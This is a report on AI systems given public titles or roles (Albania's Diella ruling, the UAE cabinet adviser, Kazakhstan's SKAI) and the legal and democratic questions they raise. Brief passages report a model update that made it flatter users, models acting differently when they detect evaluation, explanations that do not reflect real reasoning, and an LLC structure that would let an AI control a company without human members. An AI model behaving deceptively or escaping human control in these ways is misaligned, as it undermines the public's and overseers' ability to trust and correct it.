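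The institutions with a better claim to standing were the least likely to complain. Rama had wanted the arrangement, his ministers had no obvious reason to oppose him, and his party controlled the Assembly. The court said a dispute can exist even if the institutions don't admit it, but that is of limited use if nobody else can bring the case.

#### Why Diella is not a minister

Article 131(1)(e) lets the court review whether officials of constitutional bodies, including ministers, are eligible for office, whether they hold incompatible positions, and whether their election was valid. If Diella was a minister, the court could review whether it was eligible to be one.

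The court decided that there was no actual constitutional official to review, whatever term the decrees used. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a report based on the Albanian news agency ATSH, quotes the court's reasons. The court held that the virtual minister is an AI program with no physical form. It does not represent a natural person with legal capacity, cannot act independently, and has no rights of its own, so the rules on eligibility do not apply to it.

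The court also considered whether Diella could be a ministry, since an institution can be a legal person. It found that Diella lacks the organisational structure, property and legal responsibility for its actions that a ministry has. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the court concluded that Diella is a platform used to process data in procurement and tenders.

From the deputies' point of view, the result was somewhat circular. They had argued that Diella could not be a minister because it was not a person. The court agreed that it was not a person and concluded that it was not a minister, so the court could not examine its appointment as one. A human appointee who was too young or held a conflicting job could have failed the eligibility test, but the court never applied that test to Diella because Diella was not a person.

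#### What the ruling did not decide

The court decided that it could not examine the deputies' claims on their merits, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, a report from Bosnia and Herzegovina, states explicitly. It therefore did not rule that Diella's appointment was constitutional. The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes, because nobody succeeded in removing them.

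Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* reports that the Constitutional Court does not recognise Diella as a minister but rejected the opposition's request. Rama therefore keeps the wording of his decrees and may continue to present Diella as a minister, though the opposition can reply that the country's highest constitutional authority does not regard it as one.

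#### Limits on the public use of AI

The court had not dealt with AI before, and it used the case to set out some general principles. The most important is that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power. Powers come from the constitution and statutes, and belong to the bodies or officials the law gives them to. The court derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, under which public bodies may act only on a legal basis.

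Radio Nacional's account of the reasons includes several more specific requirements:

- The use of AI in exercising public power needs a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where its results can affect people's rights, duties or legal interests.
- Humans and institutions must oversee the system.
- Public bodies must ensure cybersecurity, protect personal data, and prevent discrimination and algorithmic bias.
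- It must be possible to suspend the system if there is a risk that somebody has manipulated or compromised its data.
- The body or official with the legal power remains responsible for whatever it does through AI, and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

Suppose a road-building company loses a contract after Diella gives its bid a low score. Under these principles, the contracting authority would have made the decision and would have to answer for it, and could not attribute it to the minister. The company could ask which law allowed the use of the score, who checked it, and whether that person could have changed it. The principles are similar to the English law on meaningful oversight that Sales described, although the two courts' traditions are quite different.

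It is less certain how far the principles will bind anyone. The court could have rejected the request without them, and it did not apply them to any actual use of Diella. It also did not find that Albania already has the legal framework the court called for, or say how much oversight is enough. An official who spends thirty seconds approving each score is overseeing the system in some sense, but a later case about a particular tender would have to settle whether that is sufficient.

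#### The separate opinions

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have examined the merits and struck down the provisions as incompatible with the constitution. In their view, a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, so an AI system cannot serve as one. They also rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of politics or image, because they said the title contradicted the laws on how Albania organises its administration and Council of Ministers.

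Neither the majority nor the dissenters thought that an AI system could hold a minister's powers. They disagreed about how to treat an official act that presents one as a minister anyway. The majority thought the label changed nothing in law, so the court had nothing to strike down. The dissenters objected to the label itself, because a presidential decree should not present the public with an office that the law does not allow. If citizens believe that a machine awards the contracts, they may not know which official to complain to, even though that official is still legally responsible. This favours the dissent, although it bears more on what the court should have been able to review than on whether Article 131 allowed the review.

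Another judge agreed that the request should fail but thought the majority's reasoning was longer than necessary. In this judge's view, the court could have rejected the request simply because the provisions were individual and not normative. The deputies had not asked the court to resolve a dispute over powers or to check anybody's eligibility, and a court may choose the right legal rule but may not change what the applicants have requested. The judge also warned that, because the majority considered those other procedures, somebody who later tries to use one may be told that the court has already decided the matter.

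### The UAE's advisory member

The UAE gave its system a more modest title but a much wider reach. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that the National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also be an advisory member of the Ministerial Development Council, which works under the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. He said it would support decision-making, analyse decisions immediately, give technical advice and make government policy more efficient.

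Under the UAE's constitution, the cabinet decides by a majority of its members, and the prime minister's side prevails in a tie. An adviser has no vote, so formal authority stays with the ministers.

Outsiders can't easily establish how ministers use the advice, because the same constitution makes the cabinet's deliberations secret. A minister might change a housing budget after reading the system's forecast, or might never open the forecast, and the published decision could look identical. The announcement of the system's role is evidence that the government wants the advice, but not that the advice has changed any decision. An outsider would need to know what the system recommended, what ministers intended beforehand and what they finally approved to tell whether it had.

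The number of government bodies on which an AI system sits may matter more than its seat in the cabinet. Suppose a federal board uses the system to check a spending plan, then sends the plan to the cabinet, which uses the same system to check it again. Two independent reviewers who each miss a serious error 10% of the time will both miss it in only 1% of cases. If both reviews come from one system that makes the same mistake each time, the figure stays at 10%. The cabinet would appear to have a second opinion, but the second check would add no protection. Using separate models or human reviewers would reduce this risk.

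In 2026 the UAE also turned to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction. These systems could affect decisions more directly than advice to the cabinet, depending on what permissions each agency gives them. An agent that handles trade licences, for example, might only assemble the file for an official. It might renew straightforward licences itself and pass the doubtful ones on. Or it might also refuse applications, so that a shopkeeper has to close unless she appeals. In the last case the agent would be deciding outcomes for individuals without holding any official title. The number of services that use agents would be weak evidence of how much authority has moved to AI, because it would not distinguish between these arrangements.

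### The vote on a Kazakh board

Kazakhstan is the only one of the three cases in which the AI system was announced as having a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in its national oil, uranium and railway companies. In October 2025 it announced that an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) had joined its board of directors as a voting member. The board's decisions affect a large part of the national economy, although a seat on it is not a government post.

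The legal basis for the vote is doubtful. The fund is a joint-stock company, and Kazakhstan's law on such companies allows only natural persons to be directors. The most obvious way to make SKAI's membership valid would be an exception in the separate law that governs the fund, but the fund's announcement of a vote does not establish that one exists. Without an exception, SKAI's "vote" would be an opinion that the board records alongside the votes of its legal members.

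The human directors could still give that opinion some force by agreeing to approve no investment that SKAI opposes. Each of them would then act a little like the human stand-ins in the elections, and would remain answerable for the result, since company law imposes duties on directors and not on their software.

Even a fully valid vote by an AI system would rarely be decisive. If a board of eight humans and one AI system decided by simple majority, the system's vote would settle the outcome only when the humans split four to four. If every human voted by tossing a coin, this would happen in 70 of 256 cases, or about 27%. Real directors agree on most matters, so the true figure would be much lower. SKAI could have more influence before the vote by persuading the other directors with its analysis, although the boardroom minutes would show little of this influence, unlike its vote.

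The table compares the systems, including the assistants that Albania has announced.

| System | Title | Power to decide | Responsible human | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella (Albania) | Virtual minister | None from the decrees; the Constitutional Court regards it as a tool | The prime minister for running it; for each decision, the official with the legal power | Government figures for its work on e-Albania, but none for decisions on tenders |
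| Assistants for 83 deputies (Albania) | Parliamentary assistants | None | Each deputy | An announcement, with delivery expected by the end of 2026 |
| National AI System (UAE) | Advisory member of the cabinet and federal boards | None; it has no vote | The ministers and board members | An official description of its role, which does not show its effect on decisions |
| SKAI (Kazakhstan) | Voting member of the fund's board, according to the fund | One vote, if it has a valid legal basis | The human directors | The fund's announcement, which does not show that its vote changed a result |

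## What would the law have to change for an AI to hold office?

Albania's Constitutional Court never tested whether Diella was eligible to be a minister. A government that wanted a real AI officeholder would have to deal with those eligibility conditions, and with the rules on delegation and liability that matter once the system starts work. Legislatures wrote most of these rules without software in mind, but the rules still exclude it, some more firmly than others.

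### Age and citizenship

Under Article I of the US Constitution, a member of the House of Representatives must be at least 25, must have been a US citizen for seven years and must live in the state that elects them. India's constitution also sets a minimum age of 25 for its lower house and requires citizenship. In Britain, a member of Parliament must have been at least 18 on the day of nomination.

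A minimum age is hard to apply to an AI. *AI Serving Elected Office*, an essay by Genya Coulter and Gregory Miller for an institute that works on election technology, puts VIC's earliest possible birthday in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. (Gregory Miller is not related to Victor Miller, VIC's human stand-in.) VIC would then turn 18 in 2040. But its developer could replace the model many times before then, and it is unclear whether a new model would keep the original birthday. A legislature would have to choose a starting date or drop the age requirement. Dropping it makes more sense, because years since release are a poor measure of the maturity that age limits are meant to ensure.

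Citizenship is harder because the lawmakers who set the rules for an office often can't decide who is a citizen. The Fourteenth Amendment gives US citizenship to "all persons born or naturalized in the United States", and only Congress can set the rules for naturalisation, so a city that wanted an AI mayor could not make the system a citizen. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, without explaining what rights Sophia had gained. A legislature can more easily drop the citizenship requirement for a particular office. Britain already lets Irish citizens and many Commonwealth citizens sit in the House of Commons.

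### Registration as an elector

Wyoming's secretary of state objected to VIC because it was not a "qualified elector". According to Coulter and Miller, the state's election code reserves that status for US citizens who genuinely live in Wyoming, have registered to vote and will be at least 18 on election day. VIC met none of these conditions. The code also excludes anyone whom a court has found mentally incompetent, and anyone with a felony conviction who has not regained the right to vote. Because the state constitution limits civil office to qualified electors, the legislature could not make VIC eligible just by rewriting the rules for mayors.

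India requires candidates for its lower house to be registered voters in some parliamentary constituency. New Zealand has a similar rule, which would have stopped the chatbot SAM if its developers had tried to nominate it. Candidates for the UK Parliament do not have to be on the electoral register.

Where the law requires officeholders to be voters, an AI system could hold office only if it first became a voter or if the law dropped that requirement. Dropping the requirement would be a much narrower change, because it would admit one system to one post, whereas making the system a voter would raise the question of how many other systems should vote.

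### The oath

Members of the UK Parliament must swear or affirm that they will "be faithful and bear true allegiance" to the monarch. Under an Act of 1866, a member of the Commons who votes without doing so faces a £500 penalty and loses their seat. Article VI of the US Constitution requires state and federal legislators, executive officers and judges to promise to support the Constitution. In Germany the chancellor and federal ministers take an oath, but ordinary members of the Bundestag do not.

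An AI system could recite the oath of office through a loudspeaker, and that might be enough if the oath is only a formality. If the oath requires somebody who understands the promise and can feel bound by it, whether an AI could take it depends on disputed questions about what such systems understand. The operator could also alter the system the following week, and the altered system would not have sworn anything. Instead of an oath, a statute could require the operator to show that each version follows the constitution, which an inspector could at least test.

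### Delegating public power

A legislature can avoid all of these conditions by leaving the office with a human and letting software exercise some of its powers. Several countries have done this for particular decisions:

- Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Minister's control", and treats the results as the minister's own decisions.
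- Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows benefit decisions by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".
- Germany's law on administrative procedure permits a fully automatic decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment.

The German rule would exclude the flood-defence system described at the start of this report, because choosing between towns involves judgment. The Australian section has no such limit. But neither the Australian nor the British rule makes an AI an officeholder, since a minister or official remains responsible.

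Without a statute like these, an automated output may have no legal force. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle what he owed. The tax office later said it had made no such decision. The Federal Court agreed by two to one, because the majority thought a decision required somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process.

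Legislators have less room to delegate than ministers. Article 27 of the French constitution makes the right to vote in parliament personal. A special type of statute may allow members to delegate their votes in exceptional cases, but nobody may hold more than one delegated vote. Letting an AI system cast the votes of a whole party's members would therefore require a constitutional change.

### Liability for unlawful acts

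If an official breaks the law, the victim needs somebody to sue. Under Article 34 of Germany's Basic Law, the state generally pays when a person exercising public office breaches a duty to somebody else. Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes central government liable for wrongs by its "servants or agents", but only if the servant or agent could also have been sued.

That condition could leave a gap in the government's liability. Suppose an AI officeholder runs a government harbour and carelessly orders a gate open, which sinks a fishing boat. If a human harbourmaster had given the order, the boat's owner could sue the government. But nobody can sue an AI system, so on a literal reading the government would not be liable for the system's order. The owner would have to show that some human had been careless in choosing or supervising the system, which may be difficult if everyone followed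 the manual.

In the United States, the main federal statute on violations of constitutional rights by state and local officials allows claims against "every person" responsible. A city counts as a person under that statute, but an AI mayor would not. California law offers one way to stop defendants from escaping liability by blaming an AI. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This keeps liability with people and companies, and a law creating an AI officeholder would need a similar rule for the public body that used it.

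### Why legal personhood would not be enough

Declaring AI systems legal persons would not by itself make them eligible for office. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and they still cannot sit in parliaments. They can own property, make contracts and appear in court, but they cannot meet a minimum age requirement or join the electoral register.

Legal personhood is also different from moral standing. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. A shipping company is a legal person, but few people think that dissolving it wrongs the company itself. A dog can suffer but is not a legal person. Babies have both moral standing and legal personhood, but they still can't hold office. An AI system could therefore become a legal person without anyone believing it had feelings, or have feelings and be denied personhood.

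Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, separate two kinds of personhood that discussions of AI often confuse. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them, whereas it recognises non-fictional persons, such as human beings, who already exist. They call this recognition "legal identity", a United Nations term for a status that normally begins with birth registration and ends with a death certificate. It brings basic rights, including the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery. They treat the two categories as mutually exclusive. They think this division holds even for the rivers that some countries have made legal persons, because they see the legal person as an organisation of humans with duties towards the river.

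According to one survey, every legal system that has ruled on the matter classes AI as an object. The survey calls this manageable for today's disputes over copyright and liability, but predicts contradictions if people want to marry future robots or leave them money. It tentatively favours legal identity for some advanced systems.

Neither fictional personhood nor legal identity would be enough on its own to make an AI eligible for public office. Fictional personhood would let an AI officeholder have a bank account and let the boat's owner sue it, though the claim would be worthless unless the account had money in it. Legal identity would come closer, since a registered person can have an age and a nationality, but resident foreigners also have legal identities and often cannot stand for election.

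Legal identity could also make an AI officeholder harder to remove. If the system had a right to life and due process, its lawyers could ask for a hearing before anyone switched it off, so a government that only wanted a reliable procurement officer would be better off with a system that had no legal identity.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several US states have moved to rule out personhood in advance. Representative Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, in remarks that appear in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The measures differ in wording and in how far they have progressed:

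- Idaho: section 5-346 of the state code provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and treats animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment in the same way. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates it to July 2022.
- North Dakota: the state's general definition of a "person" excludes AI. The legislature added the exclusion in 2023.
- Utah: since 2024, a governmental entity may neither grant legal personhood to AI nor recognise it. The same list covers plants, land and the weather.
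- Tennessee: Senate Bill 837 excludes AI from the definition of legal personhood. Governor Bill Lee signed it in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).
- Oklahoma: House Bill 3546 would deny AI personhood. It passed the House by 94 votes to 2, LexBlog reports, and by 20 April 2026 it had received a further "do pass" recommendation, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).
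- Ohio: House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and deny them any form of legal personhood. The Ohio House of Representatives' page on *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and by June 2026 it showed no vote. The bill will lapse with the legislature's session at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

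The five shorter measures would add little to the barriers already in place. A state that limits office to qualified electors excludes AI systems whether or not it also calls them non-persons. These laws mainly prevent a judge or city council from deciding that an AI system is a person, and Utah's wording does this most directly. They don't stop a legislature from letting software make binding decisions, as Australia has done, when everyone agrees that the software is an object. They also don't stop a human from holding office as a stand-in for an AI system.

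The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would prohibit AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or "other legal entity", and would void any such appointment. An Ohio city is legally a municipal corporation, so an opponent of an AI city manager could argue that the ban covers the post. But the bill never mentions public office, and the legislative staff's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) describes this part more narrowly, as a ban on leading a "business entity". A court might well prefer that reading, so a legislature that wants to block AI officeholders would do better to name public office explicitly.

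### Could an AI system control a company?

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that an AI system could gain many of the powers of a legal person without any new law. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can decide how it is managed largely by private agreement.

1. A woman forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that obliges the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
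3. She transfers money and other property to the company.
4. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

The AI system would still not be a legal person, but the company is one, and no human member would remain to change its instructions. The system could buy property, hire people and bring lawsuits through the company.

One objection to Bayern's method is that many states dissolve an LLC that has gone without members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern replies that some statutes let the operating agreement override this rule. He also suggests that two LLCs could own each other, so that neither would lack a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argues in a detailed reply that this misreads statutes whose drafters assumed that humans would stand behind a company. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks Bayern's method would work and considers that dangerous, because states that compete for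 company registrations have little incentive to close the loophole.

Courts have not yet settled the argument. In practice, someone would still have to pay for the servers, and banks usually ask which humans control an account, so the company would depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director. The ban on AI managers in Ohio's bill might not cover Bayern's arrangement, because the AI system holds no post in it, but another section would stop AI systems from owning or controlling property.

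#### Where companies can vote

A company controlled by an AI system could not stand for election, but in a few places it could vote or appoint voters. Businesses in the City of London, the capital's financial district, appoint voters for local elections, and those with more workers appoint more voters. Companies that own or occupy property in the City of Melbourne can appoint two people to vote. Some small towns in Delaware, such as Fenwick Island, have let companies and trusts that own property vote through a representative. In 2018, a man in Newark, Delaware, lawfully voted 31 times in a local referendum on behalf of the companies he managed.

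In each place a human casts the vote, so an AI-controlled company would need to find somebody willing to act for it. Where the ballot is secret, it could not check that the person had voted as instructed. The London system would also give little voting power to a company with no workers. Delaware's system is easier to exploit because forming another LLC is cheap, though each new company would need property in the town.

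### Who controls the "AI-run" super PAC?

Spending money is a more practical way for an organisation to influence an election. In September 2026 the activist Aaron Day launched StarkFreedom, a super PAC, in New Hampshire. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of the candidates. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that AI will power StarkFreedom's research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations. Day plans to spend up to $2.5 million promoting minor-party candidates for the US Senate, to take votes from Republicans. Griffiths counts four races, while Ballot Access News' *Aaron Day Organizes Stark Freedom PAC and Plans to Spend $2,500,000* (2026) lists six candidates in six states.

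The headline overstates the software's role. Day founded the committee, chose its aim and asked his supporters to vote for one of the candidates. Raw Story's *Spoiler campaigns deployed by political operative who cost the GOP in 2016* (2026), relaying a Semafor report, describes him as the person directing the money.

Federal law also puts a human in charge of the spending. Every political committee must have a treasurer, and it may spend nothing without authorisation from the treasurer or the treasurer's "designated agent", under the statute reproduced in govinfo's *Organization of political committees*. A committee must give the treasurer's name and address when it registers. If the post falls vacant, the committee cannot raise or spend money until it appoints a new treasurer, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Committee treasurers (2017)*. So the treasurer, whether that is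 Day or somebody else, legally controls StarkFreedom's money.

A treasurer who tried to name an AI system as the designated agent would probably fail, because American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The treasurer could still approve every one of the system's proposed advertisements without reading it, and would then be in much the same position as the flood minister.

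### From ordinary statute to constitutional amendment

How much law would have to change depends on the office. For a narrow administrative job, an ordinary statute would usually be enough. Most of what it needs is already in the Australian and British provisions, which list the decisions the system may make and make a human or public body answerable for them. If the system itself were to hold the post, the statute would also have to identify the system precisely, including which version counts and who may change it. It would have to set a term of office, provide a way to suspend the system, give people a right of appeal and close the gap in liability.

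In Britain, Parliament could allow an AI to sit in the Commons by passing an ordinary Act, because no higher law determines who may sit there. Judges could declare the Act incompatible with human rights law, but they could not strike it down. In Wyoming, even an AI mayor would require an amendment to the state constitution, which two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then the voters would have to approve.

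Opening a seat in the US Congress to an AI would be harder still, because it would take a constitutional amendment. The Supreme Court has held that neither Congress nor the states can add to the qualifications in the Constitution, and an ordinary statute could not remove them either. An amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by 38 of the 50 states.

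Germany might be unable to let an AI hold office, even by amending its constitution, the Basic Law. A two-thirds majority in each legislative chamber can amend most of it, but Article 79 protects some principles from amendment. One is that all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections, other votes and specific state bodies. The Federal Constitutional Court has long required an unbroken chain of legitimation from the people to whoever exercises that authority. Supporters of an AI officeholder could argue that an elected parliament would complete the chain by appointing it. Opponents could answer that the chain has to end with a human whom the people can hold responsible, in which case no amendment could make the appointment lawful.

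## Would an AI make a better or worse officeholder than a person?

Supporters of AI officeholders usually start with the failings of human politicians, some of whom take bribes, neglect most of their constituents, treat similar cases differently and vote on bills they have not read. An AI system might do better in all these ways, and it could leave a fuller record for outsiders to inspect. But most of these advantages depend on the people who build and run the system.

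### The case for an AI officeholder

#### Bribes

A builder who wants a road contract can bribe an official with cash or a job for a relative. An AI system has no use for either, so Albania's prime minister could promise that Diella would make tenders free of corruption. But the builder can still pay whoever writes the system's instructions. *Albania's AI Minister dilemma*, an opinion piece by an editor in Tirana published by European Western Balkans, argues that somebody could deliberately bias such a system towards favoured companies, and that the algorithm could also reproduce old patterns of favouritism. The government could then blame an "algorithmic glitch".

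A bribe would also affect more contracts, because a corrupt official can rig only the ones she handles, while one altered instruction to an AI affects every tender in the country. But auditors would have far fewer people to watch, and they could require a log of every change to the instructions. The arrangement would probably reduce corruption where the auditors are independent, but it might make corruption easier to hide where the government controls them.

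#### Attention to every constituent

A British member of Parliament represents roughly 70,000 voters and cannot talk to most of them. AI Steve was supposed to be available at any hour. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* reports that the Labour MP Mark Sewards has since launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions, and that he had to add safeguards after journalists prompted it to give some unusual replies.

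Listening to more people does not remove the conflicts between them. If 40,000 constituents want a bypass and 30,000 don't, the representative still has one vote, and the smaller group loses even if the system took in everyone's views. UnHerd's *AI Steve is a sign of our anti-democratic future* (2024) adds that an AI member would lack judgement about which policies are good, and could not win over colleagues or build coalitions. The point about coalitions has weakened since 2024, because agentic systems can now write to other members and propose compromises, but it is unclear whether human legislators would trade favours with an AI.

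An AI representative would also receive letters written by other AI systems. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that public bodies have long relied on the effort of writing to keep submissions to a manageable number. One person can now generate thousands of different, plausible submissions with almost no effort. An AI representative could read them all, which a human office could not, but it would need to work out which came from real constituents. A filter strict enough to keep out the mass-generated letters would also exclude some of those constituents.

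#### Consistency

An official may be stricter before lunch than after it, but an AI system can apply the same rule to the same file every time if its operator turns off the settings that add randomness to its output.

This lasts only as long as the operator keeps the same version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after many users reported that the model had begun to flatter them and agree with them too readily. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, an earlier draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), describes the episode. A similar update could make an AI councillor more likely to favour property developers between elections, much as a new OpenAI model could have changed VIC's decisions. Human politicians change their minds too, but voters can ask them why and hold it against them.

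A law could freeze the version for a whole term, but the councillor would then keep all its faults for four years, including any security flaws. A more workable rule might require each new version to be tested on a published set of old cases before it is installed, so that the council could see which decisions had changed and refuse the update if it disliked the changes.

Identical systems in many offices would also share their errors, as the UAE's boards and cabinet might by relying on one adviser. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century, shows that a majority is more reliable than its individual members if each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Take a planning committee of nine, each of whom judges a flood risk correctly 70% of the time. The chance that at least five are right is

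Σ (from *k* = 5 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*) ≈ 0.90.

If all nine seats belong to copies of one model that make the same errors, the figure stays at 0.70. The same would happen across a country. Three hundred planning officers who misjudge clay soils will do so in different ways, and some of them will notice the others' mistakes. If copies of one model held those jobs, they might all approve houses on the same kind of flood plain until a wet winter exposed the error.

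Human errors are also correlated, since committee members read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this but argue that AI assistants are a more pervasive shared influence, because people use them all day and in private, where nobody else can challenge a biased answer.

#### Command of detail

A system that can read a whole finance bill and check each clause against existing statutes has an advantage over a legislator who reads only the summary. Some researchers doubt that such a system would understand what an office requires. In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) looked inside three language models for patterns of activity that correspond to civic ideas such as role and responsibility. In one model, honesty scored 0.707 on their measure and civic role scored −0.047. The newest of the three did better on honesty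 but no better on civic structure. All three were small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the systems a government would consider today.

#### A record that outsiders can inspect

An operator can store every document an AI officeholder received and every answer it gave. An auditor can then rerun a decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human minister. If a bidder loses the contract when only its name is changed, the system is biased, whatever reasons it gave.

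The system's explanations are less useful. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite growing evidence that they may not reflect how it reached its answer. Courts and committees have centuries of practice in testing whether an official's stated reasons were the real ones, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do this with a model. Humans misreport their reasons too, so this is partly a difference of degree. A vendor can also use trade secrecy to keep auditors away from the model, and auditors can rerun a decision only if the vendor has kept the old version and lets them use it.

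### Accountability

Elections let voters choose a better candidate, and the prospect of that choice gives the current officeholder a reason to behave. Suppose another term is worth *W* to a mayor. She will win it with probability *r* if she stays honest and *s* if she takes a bribe worth *b*. She does better to refuse as long as

(*r* − *s*)*W* > *b*.

If another term is worth £300,000 to a mayor and taking a bribe would cut her chances of winning it from 70% to 20%, she has reason to refuse anything below £150,000. The risk of prison or disgrace raises that figure. A mayor who cannot stand again has no next term to lose, and this seems to matter in practice. In a study of audits of Brazilian towns, the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could seek re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not.

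An AI system has no career to lose, so voters could not discipline it by threatening to vote it out. But it also has no use for a bribe, and a defender can reply that an officeholder without temptations does not need threats. This is a good reply about bribery but a less convincing one about neglect. A mayor who fears losing the next election will visit the estate where nobody has collected the rubbish, to find out what is making people angry before they vote. An AI mayor would do this only if its designers had made it an aim, and angry voters could not frighten it into adopting a better one.

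Investigators can summon a human official, question her under oath and ask a court to punish her. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that she has a reputation to protect and a sense of moral responsibility. A model has neither. Besides deterring misconduct, punishment matters to people who have suffered from a decision. They often want somebody to admit fault and face consequences, and deleting the model is unlikely to satisfy them.

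#### Replacing the system

Voters could still remove an AI officeholder and choose another, and they might choose better than they do now. Before the election, every AI candidate could decide the same 500 cases, and voters or journalists could compare the answers. Human candidates can't offer anything so specific. But the comparison would be misleading if a system behaved differently in office than in the test, and safety researchers have seen models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation.

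Replacing an AI officeholder also requires a real alternative, and two candidates that run on the same company's model would give voters little choice. The government must also be able to manage without the old system. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this problem dependency: once an agency has let its experienced staff go, the delegation becomes hard to reverse even if the system performs badly.

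#### Making the operator liable

The company that runs the system does have something to lose, so a legislature could make it liable for harm the system causes. Liability would give the company a good reason to test the system and fix its faults. But courts award damages for unlawful harm, and most of what voters punish is lawful. If an AI councillor votes to close a popular library, nobody can sue over the vote, but a human councillor might well lose her seat for it at the next election.

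A contract could fill this gap by tying the operator's fee to re-election. The operator would then have a mayor's motive to please the public, along with a mayor's temptations, and would in effect become the politician. But if it ran systems in 200 towns, no single town's voters could threaten much of its income. Replacement and liability would therefore do part of what elections do, but neither would make the officeholder itself care about the result.

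### Whose values would the system apply?

Developers write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out how a model should behave, what it should refuse and how it should treat disputed subjects. A government that buys the model gets these choices with it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the term "normative centralization" for the resulting shift of decisions about values from elected officials to a few companies. Better engineering would not prevent this shift, because it can happen even when a model works exactly as its developer intended.

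Staying neutral is harder for an AI officeholder than for an office tool. A developer may reasonably train a chatbot to stay neutral on abortion, but an AI councillor has to vote on whether to fund a clinic, and even abstaining might decide the matter. To vote, it must weigh the competing claims, and how it weighs them will come from its training or from somebody's instructions.

Governments do not have to accept the defaults. According to the same draft, buyers can often add their own instructions or train the model further, and a country with enough computing power can adapt an open model, whose files anybody may download and run. In experiments, representative groups of citizens drafted a model's constitution, and the resulting models were about as safe as the developer's version and less biased. But the draft predicts that many agencies will take the default because it comes with support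 and guarantees, and argues that somebody still has to decide whose values go in.

A statute could require the legislature to write the AI's instructions itself, which would return the large choices to elected people. Legislators could not foresee every case, however, and the developer's defaults would decide the cases their instructions didn't cover. Human officials also fill gaps in the law with their own values, but there are thousands of them and they disagree with one another.

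### What the public would accept

Articles about AI politicians still cite two old polls. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported in 2019 that one in four people in eight European countries preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. The university's 2021 poll covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, and more than half of the Europeans wanted AI to replace some of their national legislators. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reported that 69% of respondents in Britain opposed the idea, as did 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. Both polls came before ChatGPT, so few respondents had talked to a capable system.

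In a later survey, *Democracy by algorithm* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament decide and AI that decides instead of them. Respondents in both countries were cautious but preferred AI that helps, and the British were especially opposed to replacement. People who agreed with statements such as "AI scares me" were much less supportive, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, the press release for the study. The same team's follow-up, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), found people in both countries fairly open to AI in routine administration and less so where decisions involve discretion. Many people may also accept AI having a minority say in decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of the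 sample approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%.

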